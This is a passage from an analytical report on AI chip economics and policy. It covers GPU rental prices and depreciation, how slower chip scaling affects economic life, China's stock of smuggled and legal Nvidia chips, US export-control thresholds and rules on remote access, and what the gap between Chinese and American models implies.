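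The A100's rental price gives some idea of how long that might take. Amazon first rented it out at $4.10 an hour in 2020, and it now rents for $1.02 to $1.58, a fall of about 18% a year. If the H100's rental price fell at the same rate, it would reach $1.19 in about four and a half years, when the design will be roughly nine years old.

### When power is scarce

The calculation changes if a site has no spare power, because an old chip then takes up power that a newer one could use. The owner has to compare what each would earn per kilowatt. The table uses EconoTimes' rental rates and the same 70% utilization. It assumes that a B200 costs $60,000, including its share of the system, spread over five years.

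| | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Power per chip | 1.4 kW | 2.0 kW |
| Rent per hour | $2.95 | $9.52 |
| Yearly rent per kilowatt | $12,900 | $29,200 |
| Yearly purchase cost per kilowatt | already paid | $6,000 |
| Left to cover power and space | $12,900 | $23,200 |

Power and space cost about the same per kilowatt for the H100 and the B200, so replacing an H100 with a B200 would bring in an extra $10,000 a year per kilowatt. At these prices, the H100 is worth replacing even though it is still very profitable. The swap would no longer be worthwhile if the B200's rent fell to about $6.20 while the H100's stayed the same, which could easily happen because rents are volatile. The H200's rent rose 14.7% in one week to $6.88, more than twice the H100's rent, though the two chips differ mainly in memory.

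A shortage of power can also keep old chips in use. Many older data centres cannot power or cool Nvidia's GB200 rack, which draws 145 kilowatts, so their owners cannot simply swap in the new chips. And if developers cannot find power for new chips elsewhere, they have to keep renting old ones. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* gives both as reasons for the cloud company CoreWeave's contract to rent out A100s into 2029.

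Power may not stay the main constraint. In *Datacenters 2027*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) count 60 gigawatts of data centres under construction and suggest that chips could become the bottleneck instead. Owners would then keep using their H100s because they would have no newer chips to replace them with.

### What rents have done

H100 rental prices fell steeply for two years and then recovered. The figures below come from Zeoli, except the last, which comes from EconoTimes.

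| Date | Type of price | H100 rent per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | Market rate | over $8 |
| Mid-2024 | Spot | $4.77 |
| Early 2025 | Spot | $3.60 |
| October 2025 | One-year contract | $1.70 |
| March 2026 | One-year contract | $2.35 |
| September 2026 | Spot | $2.75 |
| Late November 2026 | Implied | $2.95 |

Different types of rental price are not strictly comparable. In mid-October, for example, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) found a typical advertised rate of $3.53, almost 30% above what customers were paying. But the price of one-year contracts, compared only with itself, rose 38% in five months.

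SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that H100 rents rose, although most observers had expected them to fall once the more efficient Blackwell chips arrived. Demand from AI agents and from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, grew faster than supply. Memory prices also rose so sharply that some companies delayed buying new servers. By March, customers were renewing H100 contracts at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier. SemiAnalysis helps arrange such rentals and sells data about them, so it benefits from an active market, but CoreWeave also reported rising prices for its older chips.

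Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* gives a reason why demand for old chips could last. The cheapest suitable open-weight model completes a task for about a fifth of what a comparable closed model costs, and a company can run one on rented GPUs of any age. (Ornn sells GPU price data too.)

The shortage may already be easing. In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic had handed back chips and that SpaceX had cut its rent for Blackwell chips from $15.50 an hour to about $11. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, points out that rents rose during 2026 while the price of the tokens that AI companies sell fell sharply. Customers are using more AI, but their spending has slowed. Rents cannot indefinitely exceed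 what the chips' output earns, so the 2026 recovery is good evidence that old chips are useful but weaker evidence that their rents will hold up.

### The dispute over depreciation

Companies depreciate servers in their accounts, spreading the cost over each server's expected life. In January 2020 Amazon lengthened this period from three years to four. According to theCUBE Research, it did so because Moore's law was slowing and it could put its servers to use for longer. Other cloud companies followed, and six years became common.

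That is direct evidence that slower scaling extends the life of computing equipment, though it concerns ordinary servers. Companies also have another reason to choose long lives, because a longer depreciation period lowers each year's expense and raises reported profit. *The Useful Life Question* notes that Microsoft expected its move from four years to six to add about $3.7 billion to its operating income in one year. National Law Review reports that in 2025 Amazon shortened the period for some of its servers, while Meta lengthened its own again.

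The investor Michael Burry argues that AI chips stay economically useful for only two or three years, and that depreciating them over that period would cut the big cloud companies' reported earnings by more than $176 billion over a few years. Nvidia replied that its customers depreciate the chips over four to six years, based on how long they have seen the chips stay useful.

Part of the disagreement comes from different definitions of obsolescence. Fortune (2026) reports that Brightman considers an asset obsolete once its revenue no longer covers its purchase cost, running cost and cost of capital. That is the right test for deciding whether to buy a chip, but a chip that fails it can still be worth running, because switching it off doesn't recover the purchase price. Such a chip loses money for its investors but still adds to a country's computing power.

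In Zeoli's figures, the return on a chip depends heavily on when the owner bought it. An H100 bought for $40,000 in late 2023, including its share of the system, would have earned $32,500 after running costs in its first year, $17,800 in its second and $14,700 in its third. It would have paid for itself well before the end of the second year. A buyer who paid the same price but could charge only the March 2026 contract rate would earn about $12,000 a year after running costs and need more than three years to recover the price. Both chips should keep running, even though the second was a weaker investment.

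### What slower scaling changes

A chip's rent falls mainly because newer chips can do the same work for less. Suppose competition pushes rents down to the full cost of doing the work on the newest chip. On Zeoli's figures, the purchase price of an H100 comes to $1.30 per rented hour over five years, and running it costs another $0.40, for a total of $1.70. The H100 becomes uneconomic when a newer chip can do an hour of its work for $0.40, purchase included. Costs have to fall by a factor of 4.3, which takes 2.1 halvings:

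economic life = years for the cost to halve × log₂(full cost when new ÷ running cost)

The H100 has an economic life of about 4.2 years if the cost of computing halves every two years, and about 8.4 years if it halves every four. A chip's economic life therefore grows in proportion to the time computing costs take to halve.

The doubling times that Del Sozzo and colleagues found for 16-bit performance and price imply that performance per dollar doubled about every two years, which is close to the faster rate. If better processes were the only source of progress, costs would fall much more slowly. At Dally's estimate of one doubling every 7.6 years, the formula gives a competitive life of about 16 years, though software support would probably end sooner. The A100 has already outlasted the formula's prediction for a two-year halving time, because demand grew too fast for competition to push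 rents down to the cost of newer chips.

Where power is plentiful, energy efficiency gives owners little reason to replace old chips. A B200 does about 1.75 times as much 8-bit arithmetic per kilowatt as an H100, so moving an H100's work to a B200 would cut its annual electricity bill from $980 to $560. But the work would take up 40% of a B200, which costs $24,000 at the price assumed above, and saving $420 a year doesn't justify that expense. Where power is scarce, efficiency determines how much a site can earn, so old chips stay competitive longer if energy per operation falls slowly. Each new node still cuts power by about 30%, so slower scaling has so far given old chips only limited protection from more efficient ones.

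### Why a useful chip may not be competitive

A chip that easily pays its way can still be a negligible part of the world's computing power. Suppose purchases of computing power grow by a factor g every year. If buyers add 1 unit this year, they added 1/g last year and 1/g² the year before. Adding up the whole series gives the total stock, and the part older than n years is the same series divided by gⁿ. So, if nobody retires any chips:

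share of computing power older than n years = g^−n

Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. The table compares this with a case in which chips stop improving but the number sold keeps growing at the same rate as before. That number grows about 1.8 times a year if better chips account for 36% annual growth in computing power, as Rahman estimates.

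| Chips older than | Share at 2.5× a year | Share at 1.8× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 40% | 56% |
| 2 years | 16% | 31% |
| 3 years | 6% | 17% |
| 5 years | 1% | 5% |

At the current growth rate, chips over three years old supply about one-sixteenth of total computing power. Their share would be about one-twelfth if growth slowed to 2.3 times a year, and only about one-sixth if chips stopped improving entirely. Old chips' share shrinks mostly because companies keep buying many more chips, which slower scaling does not prevent.

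New chips take time to install, so older ones lose their competitiveness with a delay. IFP, an American think tank, reports that Hopper chips, the generation of the H100 and H200, were the main chips in 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters in December 2025, when the H100 was three years old. IFP expected Hopper chips to remain very useful for frontier work throughout 2026. A competitive life of three or four years fits both the cluster data and the formula.

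### China's stock of Nvidia chips

Most estimates of China's stock of AI chips are in H100-equivalents, which ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calculates from peak 8-bit speed. That measure undervalues some of the chips Nvidia sold legally. The H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with American limits, has about 15% of the H100's 8-bit speed but reads its memory almost 20% faster, so its rating greatly understates how well it produces answers.

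Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Indictments and investigative reports alone point to nearly 300,000, which Epoch AI says is about a quarter of what China obtained through legal imports and its own production. This implies that legal imports and domestic production supplied about 1.2 million, and that China's total was about 1.9 million if the median smuggling estimate is right.

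Legal Nvidia chips supply less computing power than one would expect from IDC's count of 2.2 million cards for 2025, because many of those cards were probably weak. If all of Huawei's chips that year were 910Cs, its output would equal up to 600,000 H100s. Legally bought Nvidia chips would then supply roughly as much computing power as smuggled ones.

Later estimates of smuggling are higher. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts this to as many as 1.5 million GPUs, which assumes one kilowatt each. The total computing power also depends heavily on the mix of chips. Counting each chip's share of the whole system's power use, 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.1 million H100s, or 750,000 B200s with the computing power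 of 1.9 million H100s.

Some of the smuggled chips are recent. EconoTimes describes Chinese filings in which a rack of 72 Blackwell Ultra chips at a Shanghai site was collateral for a $14 million loan. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found signs of Blackwell chips in Chinese models, though a company can also train a model on chips it rents abroad. Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that smuggled and remotely rented chips together provide almost half of the computing power China uses.

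### What the stock can still do

These chips can still train large models. A developer running 100,000 H100s for 100 days would use more than eleven times as many chip-days as Meta used in the 54 days of Llama 3.1 training. Epoch AI's median estimate of China's smuggled stock is more than six times as large as that developer's, and roughly equals the stock that xAI, a leading American laboratory, had at the end of 2025. But xAI could plan its whole stock around its own models, while China's smuggled chips are probably spread among many owners and sites.

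Existing chips can also serve many users. At the H100's published decode speed with DeepSeek-R1, 100,000 of them could generate about 19 trillion tokens a day, or 13,000 for every person in China. Real services would get less from each chip, since they also have to process prompts and demand varies through the day. The chips could still easily support ordinary chat, though AI agents can use far more tokens per person.

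Old Nvidia chips should also have a longer economic life in China than elsewhere. A Chinese company without access to newer Nvidia chips compares its H100s with Huawei's chips rather than with Rubin, as an American company would. Even the Ascend 960DT would only match the H100's 8-bit speed, and Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years. Chip failures are unlikely to force them to switch, since a stock of 660,000 H100s would lose about 5,000 a year at Delta's replacement rate.

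China's share of the world's AI computing power will fall quickly unless it keeps adding chips. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled computing power is about 3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, which implies a world stock of about 22 million H100-equivalents. China's estimated 1.9 million would be between 8% and 9% of that. If the world's stock grows 2.5 times a year, the same chips would make up 3.4% of it by the end of 2026 and 1.4% by the end of 2027. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped Google-designed AI chips equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone, slightly more than China's entire estimated stock at the end of 2025.

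Longer chip lives also help the companies with the most chips. If two countries' purchases grow at the same rate, keeping every chip for six years instead of three increases both stocks by the same percentage. A follower gains proportionally more if its purchases grow more slowly, because a larger share of its chips is old. For example, if the leader's purchases grow 2.5-fold a year and the follower's grow 1.5-fold, the longer life adds 6% to the leader's stock and 30% to the follower's. A tenfold gap would shrink to about eightfold, though the leader would still gain about twice as much computing power as the follower.

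## Whether export controls can hold a lead as scaling slows

The rest of the fifth premise is that the lead protected by export controls will erode as scaling slows. Whether it does depends on how the lead is measured, and controls can succeed on one measure and fail on another. The lead could be the number of years SMIC trails TSMC, the performance ratio between the two sides' AI chips, or the difference in total computing power. Total computing power counts all of a country's chips, so a country can make up for weaker chips by having more of them.

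| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| SMIC's lag behind TSMC in density | about 5 years (2023) | over 8 years (late 2028, estimate) |
| TSMC's best density ÷ SMIC's best | 2.4 (2023) | 2.3 (late 2028, estimate) |
| 8-bit speed of Nvidia's newest chip ÷ Huawei's | 3 (2025) | 17 (late 2026), 8.5 (early 2027, planned) |
| Nvidia's yearly output of computing power ÷ Huawei's | 20 (2025) | 50 (2027, forecast) |

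The densities combine Ahmad and Wagner's figures with the gains TSMC expects from its later nodes. The 2028 figures assume that SMIC reaches the hypothetical N+4 that year and that TSMC starts making A14 on schedule. The output ratios use McGuire's high case for Huawei.

On these figures, SMIC falls three years further behind TSMC between 2023 and 2028, but the density gap stays about the same because TSMC's progress has slowed. TSMC's density gain over the eight years from N5 to A14 is slightly smaller than its gain over the five years from its first 7 nm process to N3E.

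The other two gaps have little to do with slower nodes. The gap per chip jumped in 2026 because Huawei shrank its dies just as Nvidia launched Rubin, and it should halve when the Ascend 960DT arrives. The gap in output keeps growing because Nvidia sells more and faster chips every year.

### How the rules measure a chip

American export rules rate an AI chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations it can perform per second multiplied by the bit length of those operations. Del Sozzo and colleagues explain that if a chip supports several bit lengths, the highest result counts. Speed gained by skipping zeros does not count.

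Nvidia rates the H100 at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. The TPP is the same at 16 bits, because the chip performs half as many operations on numbers twice as long. The H20, made for export, performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second and has a TPP of 2,368.

A limit on TPP alone would let a company sell several small chips, each just under the limit, to do the work of one large one. The rules therefore also use performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the die in square millimetres. Under the thresholds in force in January 2025, the strictest controls covered any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, and any chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. Lighter controls covered two further groups:

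- chips with a TPP from 2,400 to 4,800 and a performance density from 1.6 to 5.92;
- chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density from 3.2 to 5.92.

The H100's die is just over 800 square millimetres, and its performance density is about 19, far above every limit. The H20's die is equally large but has much less working arithmetic hardware, so its performance density is only about 2.9. The H20 falls outside the first group because its TPP is 1.3% below the threshold, and outside the second because its performance density is about a tenth below the threshold.

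### Why a fixed limit ages

The 4,800 threshold is just below the 4,992 TPP of Nvidia's A100 from 2020. By 2025, Nvidia's B300 had reached about 56,000, more than 11 times as much. A fixed limit becomes stricter relative to the best chips at the rate the leader improves. If Nvidia's chips had doubled in performance only every four years, the B300 would have been at about 2.4 times the limit. Slower progress would therefore keep a threshold close to its intended severity.

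Export limits also become less effective as Chinese chipmakers improve. Huawei's Ascend 910C has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 12,500, which is 2.6 times the export threshold and five times the H20's TPP. Once Chinese companies can make chips above the threshold, it no longer determines the best chip a Chinese developer can use, though it still affects how many good chips the country has.

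Neither measure counts memory bandwidth, where the H20 beats the 910C by about 25%.

### The H20, the H200 and Beijing's refusal

In April 2025 the United States began requiring licences for the H20 as well. That summer it agreed to grant them in return for 15% of the revenue, but Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip. After meeting Xi Jinping later that year, President Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers.

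The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on January 15. Officials previously denied such licences by default. They now review applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes a second. The H200, which has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but more and faster memory, falls below both limits. Nvidia's B200 exceeds both, with a TPP of at least 40,000 and a memory bandwidth of 8 terabytes a second.

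The rule also caps shipments of a given chip to China at half the number shipped to customers in the United States. An exporter has to show that the sale will not delay American orders or take up factory capacity needed for American users. An American laboratory must test samples before export, so chips made in Taiwan have to pass through the United States, where a 25% tariff applies.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The first deliveries under Chinese import licences came in August. Each buyer had American permission for up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

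Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter ending October 25 and then stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia gave no reason. Reuters had reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

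The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. If the $2.4 billion had paid for all of these chips, each would have cost $4,000, far below the market price. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of them as sales or the figure is too high.

If the figure is right, the chips in Hong Kong could do as much arithmetic as 600,000 H100s. That is almost a third of China's estimated stock at the end of 2025 and about two-thirds of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. By November, the Chinese government was the main obstacle to these chips.

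### How far one decision moved the gap

Del Sozzo and colleagues measured how much the American export rules limit the chips a foreign buyer can get. They calculated the total processing performance (TPP) of the Nvidia data-centre chips in their dataset, applied the rules of 2022 and 2025, and found the best chip Nvidia could have exported each year. They then compared that chip with the best one available in the United States, which by 2025 was the B300.

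Under the January 2025 thresholds, the B300 had 23.6 times the TPP of the best exportable chip, the H20. Approving the H200 cut that gap to 3.54 times. The gap was also 3.54 times under the 2022 rules, because they let Nvidia sell the H800, which had slower links than the H100 but the same arithmetic speed. Approving the H200 also cut the gap in TPP per dollar from 5.16 times to 2.57 times.

The H200's TPP is 6.7 times the H20's, so the two TPP gaps differ by the same factor. Nvidia's 16-bit performance has doubled every 1.43 years, a rate at which a 6.7-fold gain takes almost four years. Better manufacturing alone, at the pace in Dally's account, would take about 20 years to deliver the same gain. A single licensing decision can therefore change the permitted gap as much as several years of technical progress.

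The change was smaller in practice. Del Sozzo and colleagues assume that the controls work and that nobody outside American control sells a comparable chip, but Huawei sells one, the 910C. The B300's advantage over the 910C was already down to about 4.5 times, and the H200's TPP is only about a quarter higher than the 910C's. Chinese developers would have benefited mainly from the H200's software and the number of chips available.

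The B300's TPP also reflects its 4-bit speed. In 8-bit arithmetic, it is only 2.3 times as fast as the H200. But the gap in TPP grows again with Rubin, which has 9 to 13 times the H200's TPP, depending on which estimate of Rubin's speed is right. Huawei's 960DT, due in early 2027, would on paper match the H200's TPP and have about twice its memory bandwidth.

### Chips rented abroad

Limits on shipping chips to China do not stop a Chinese company from renting them in Malaysia. Grunewald estimates that rented and smuggled chips together provide almost half of the computing power China uses. The United States tried to restrict rentals with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026.

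The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers need a licence for advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is a combined TPP of 12 million, whether in a single data centre or across several that share work over a network, so an operator can't stay under it by dividing a customer's chips between linked sites.

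The limit of twelve million is small for an AI developer. It equals about 760 H100s, whereas Meta used 16,000 to train Llama 3.1. It also equals about 214 B300s, or between 60 and 86 Rubin chips, depending on which estimate of Rubin's speed is right. A single 72-chip Rubin rack would therefore come close to the limit or exceed it. Because this limit is fixed too, fewer chips will be enough to reach it as Nvidia makes them faster.

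Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports an exemption for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. The exemption could be hard to police because the same chips can run many kinds of program.

The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for companies based in the United States. It gives chip factories fewer ways to show that a customer's design falls outside the controls. That should make it harder to repeat the arrangement through which Huawei obtained about 3 million dies from TSMC.

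Congress may go further. Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026) reported in July that lawmakers were adding three export-control measures to the annual defence bill. According to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), Senator Tim Scott on December 3 gave congressional leaders the last approval they needed to attach a package of three bills to the bill. The best-known, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Licence applications for those chips already face a presumption of denial, so the act would mainly stop a president from changing that policy as quickly as Trump did with the H200.

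### The case that any lead is temporary

Chiang has argued since 2017 that the slowdown gives Chinese chipmakers a chance to catch up. Del Sozzo and colleagues see little evidence, past or present, that a performance gap created by export controls lasts long. They cite the first industrial revolution, when Britain restricted exports of textile machinery and the knowledge of how to build it. The machines spread to the United States and continental Europe anyway, and Britain abolished the restrictions in the mid-nineteenth century. Del Sozzo and colleagues recommend spending on research at the frontier instead.

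The comparison fits in one respect, because skilled people still carry technology across borders, as the former ASML engineers on China's EUV project did. But a prototype is far from commercial production, and ASML depends on many specialised suppliers. Defenders of the controls can also accept that the lead is temporary, because a delay of five or ten years could be very valuable if the next few years of AI matter most.

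Chiang's prediction has not come true yet. A slowdown should have reduced TSMC's density advantage over SMIC, but TSMC's density has stayed at about 2.3 or 2.4 times SMIC's since 2023 because SMIC has slowed too. Chiang also expected Moore's law to reach its physical limits within a decade of 2017. With a year left, density gains have shrunk a lot, but TSMC plans another node for 2028. Del Sozzo and colleagues set no date for the gap to close, which makes their view hard to test.

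The 2020 CSET paper suggested that coordinated controls could keep China from making state-of-the-art AI chips for at least a decade, and that view has held up better. Six years later, Huawei's newest AI chip is still far slower than Nvidia's. The controls were less coordinated than the paper proposed, so they have arguably worked better than their design gave reason to expect.

### Whether the follower stalls first

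Stratechery argued in October 2023 that China would fall further behind without EUV as long as Moore's law continued. A month earlier, by contrast, Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023) of SemiAnalysis had written in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* that the controls were failing. If the restrictions did not change, they expected Huawei and SMIC to have a true 5 nm chip, with more than 130 million transistors per square millimetre, in 2025 or 2026.

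They reasoned mostly from cost. They estimated that making a 5 nm chip without EUV would raise lithography costs by 55–60%. Lithography is only about 30% of the cost of processing a wafer, so the total would rise by 17 or 18%, which they rounded to 20%. Lower yields would raise the cost further, but a government willing to subsidize production could afford it.

They were right about the date but too optimistic about the process. N+3, still SMIC's latest known process, arrived in late 2025 with a density of 113 million transistors per square millimeter. Ahmad, who also worked on the 2026 teardown, now puts it in the same class as TSMC's N6.

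The reason SMIC fell short of Patel and colleagues' forecast is unclear. The forecast assumed unchanged restrictions, but the United States tightened them a month later and again in December 2024. SMIC may have had trouble getting tools, or repeated patterning may have been harder than expected. Either way, SMIC's growing lag supports Stratechery's view that the lack of EUV holds China back.

Stratechery's conclusion also depends on how fast TSMC improves. If SMIC stopped improving altogether and TSMC still doubled density every two years, TSMC's density advantage would grow by about 41% a year. At TSMC's recent pace of one doubling every nine years, it would grow by only 8% a year. The energy advantage would grow by about 13% a year, since TSMC has been halving the power a circuit needs every five and a half years. Denying China EUV still works, but each year of denial now widens the transistor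 gap by less.

Patel and colleagues thought the United States and its allies could stop China's progress completely. The first restrictions they listed were on immersion lithography machines, the servicing of existing equipment and light-sensitive coatings. China still imports immersion machines, which Stratechery leaves out by focusing on EUV. New limits on these machines would affect how many wafers China can make as well as how finely it can pattern them.

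### The argument from quantity

McGuire and Epoch AI give more weight to how many chips China can make than to how good its best chip is. Both estimate Huawei's output of computing power in 2026 at about 4% of Nvidia's, and McGuire expects the share to fall. Even Del Sozzo and colleagues, who think the technical gap will not last, cite Huawei's small production as a reason selling H200s to China could matter.

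Even if Nvidia's chips stopped improving, Huawei would still need many times more working dies and memory to match Nvidia's output. Slower scaling helps Huawei only because new factories would not become outdated so quickly.

Forecasts of Chinese AI chip output have been both too high and too low, which is a reason for caution. In 2023, Patel and colleagues thought SMIC could easily reach 30,000 wafers a month at 7 nm, enough for more than 10 million H100-sized dies a year at a 50% yield. The US Commerce Department predicted that China would make 200,000 AI chips in 2025. Huawei made about 800,000 that year, many of them with TSMC's dies.

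The Patel estimate focused on lithography machines. It also rested partly on second-hand reports that SMIC's process had about 0.14 defects per square centimetre. If defects fell at random, an H100-sized die would have a yield of about 32%, so reaching 50% would require selling many dies with faulty cores. According to the article, nothing then limited China's access to equipment for advanced packaging or HBM. The United States restricted that access in December 2024, and memory became one of Huawei's main problems.

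A wide gap in national chip output also matters less if a government wants to train one strong model or run military software, which takes only a small fraction of the chips that American cloud companies own. Running AI agents throughout an economy takes far more chips. Controls on quantity are therefore better at limiting how widely China can use AI than at preventing it from building any particular system.

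Governments can also change a lead in quantity faster than any other kind of lead. If Beijing had let in all the H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong, China would have gained more computing power than Huawei makes in half a year, with no improvement in Chinese manufacturing.

### Whether controls build up China's chip industry

Another objection is that controls hurt the United States in the long run by guaranteeing Chinese chipmakers a market. A Chinese cloud company that can't buy Nvidia's chips has to buy Huawei's, and Huawei can use the revenue and the customer's complaints to improve its next generation of chips. American Affairs reported in late 2024 that American toolmakers were making this argument to their government. A group of lawmakers wrote that the controls had put some of the toolmakers in a "death spiral". The toolmakers have a financial interest in the argument because they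 lose sales under the controls.

The article's stronger evidence is Huawei's response to losing TSMC as a supplier in 2020. The company set up its own manufacturing subsidiary, invested in chip factories and suppliers, and recruited teams of equipment engineers. One observer said that China's main economic planning agency had given it "a blank check". Huawei had much less reason to do any of this while TSMC was making its chips.

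By November 2026, some Chinese commentators thought that American policy no longer made a difference. Xiang Ligang, who heads a technology institute in Beijing, said that China would keep replacing foreign chips whether the United States tightened its controls or relaxed them. He expected much larger breakthroughs over the next three years.

The H200 episode supports the first part of that prediction. The United States relaxed its controls and ten Chinese companies won approval to buy H200s, but Beijing kept most of the chips out. The companies evidently wanted Nvidia's chips, so China's own government now helps guarantee the market for Chinese ones.

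That weakens the case for lifting the controls to slow China down. If Beijing will protect its chipmakers regardless, American sales would take less business from Huawei than the toolmakers' argument implies. But the earlier controls may have convinced Beijing that it could not rely on American suppliers, in which case relaxing them now would come too late. The evidence doesn't show which explanation is right.

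Xiang's second claim is harder to judge. Xiang cites China's mass production of lithography equipment as one example of progress, but the machines SMEE has recently promoted are dry ones, which cannot replace the imported machines SMIC needs for its finest layers. SMIC now earns 90.8% of its revenue in China, which shows where the demand is but gives little indication of how good its best process is.

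Controls also make the lead harder to measure. American Affairs reports that China's supercomputing centres stopped announcing new systems after the United States restricted exports to them in 2015. In May 2024, China's chip industry association warned its members not to share technical details with journalists and outside consultants. Governments that base their limits on what China can make therefore have to rely more on teardowns and leaks.

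### What the gap between AI models can show

Chinese AI models have so far stayed close to the leading models, though they should fall behind if chip controls work. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public.

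The gap varies by task. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes British and American government tests of an earlier version, Kimi K3, in July 2026. In one test, models tried to exploit 41 known flaws in a piece of browser software. The most serious result was running the model's own code on the target, which the best closed models achieved for about 20 of the flaws and Kimi K3 for none. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the leading American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest closed models.

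These tests may exaggerate the difference users would see, because the testers switched off some of the closed models' safeguards. Raschka's comparison leaves out models that laboratories have not released, so it may understate the real gap.

A three-month lag in models is much shorter than China's shortage of chips would suggest. China had an estimated 8–9% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If the world's total grows 2.5-fold a year, that is about as much as the whole world had 2.7 years earlier. Models lag less than national computing power because a laboratory needs only enough chips for its own work. Developers can also learn from published research and train their models on the answers of better ones (distillation).

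The short lag is therefore poor evidence that Chinese hardware is catching up. Much of the computing power behind Chinese models comes from Nvidia chips that companies bought, smuggled or rented. DeepSeek reportedly used a few thousand H800s for its well-known models and reorganised the work to get around the slower links between them. That is evidence of good engineering on American chips. DeepSeek's later attempt to train on Huawei's chips failed.

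Moonshot thinks the time between its major releases would double to a year or more if it lost all access to Nvidia chips abroad, according to unnamed sources in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026). The estimate is second-hand, and a company facing new restrictions may overstate the damage in the hope of softening them. Still, it suggests that Moonshot depends on foreign hardware and has no equally good supply of Chinese chips.

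The November rule will be a better test. If Chinese laboratories lose their rented chips in February 2027 and their models then slip from three months behind to six or more, foreign hardware was probably keeping them close. If the gap doesn't grow within a year or so, either the rule has loopholes or computing power matters less for catching up than the American and Chinese governments seem to believe.
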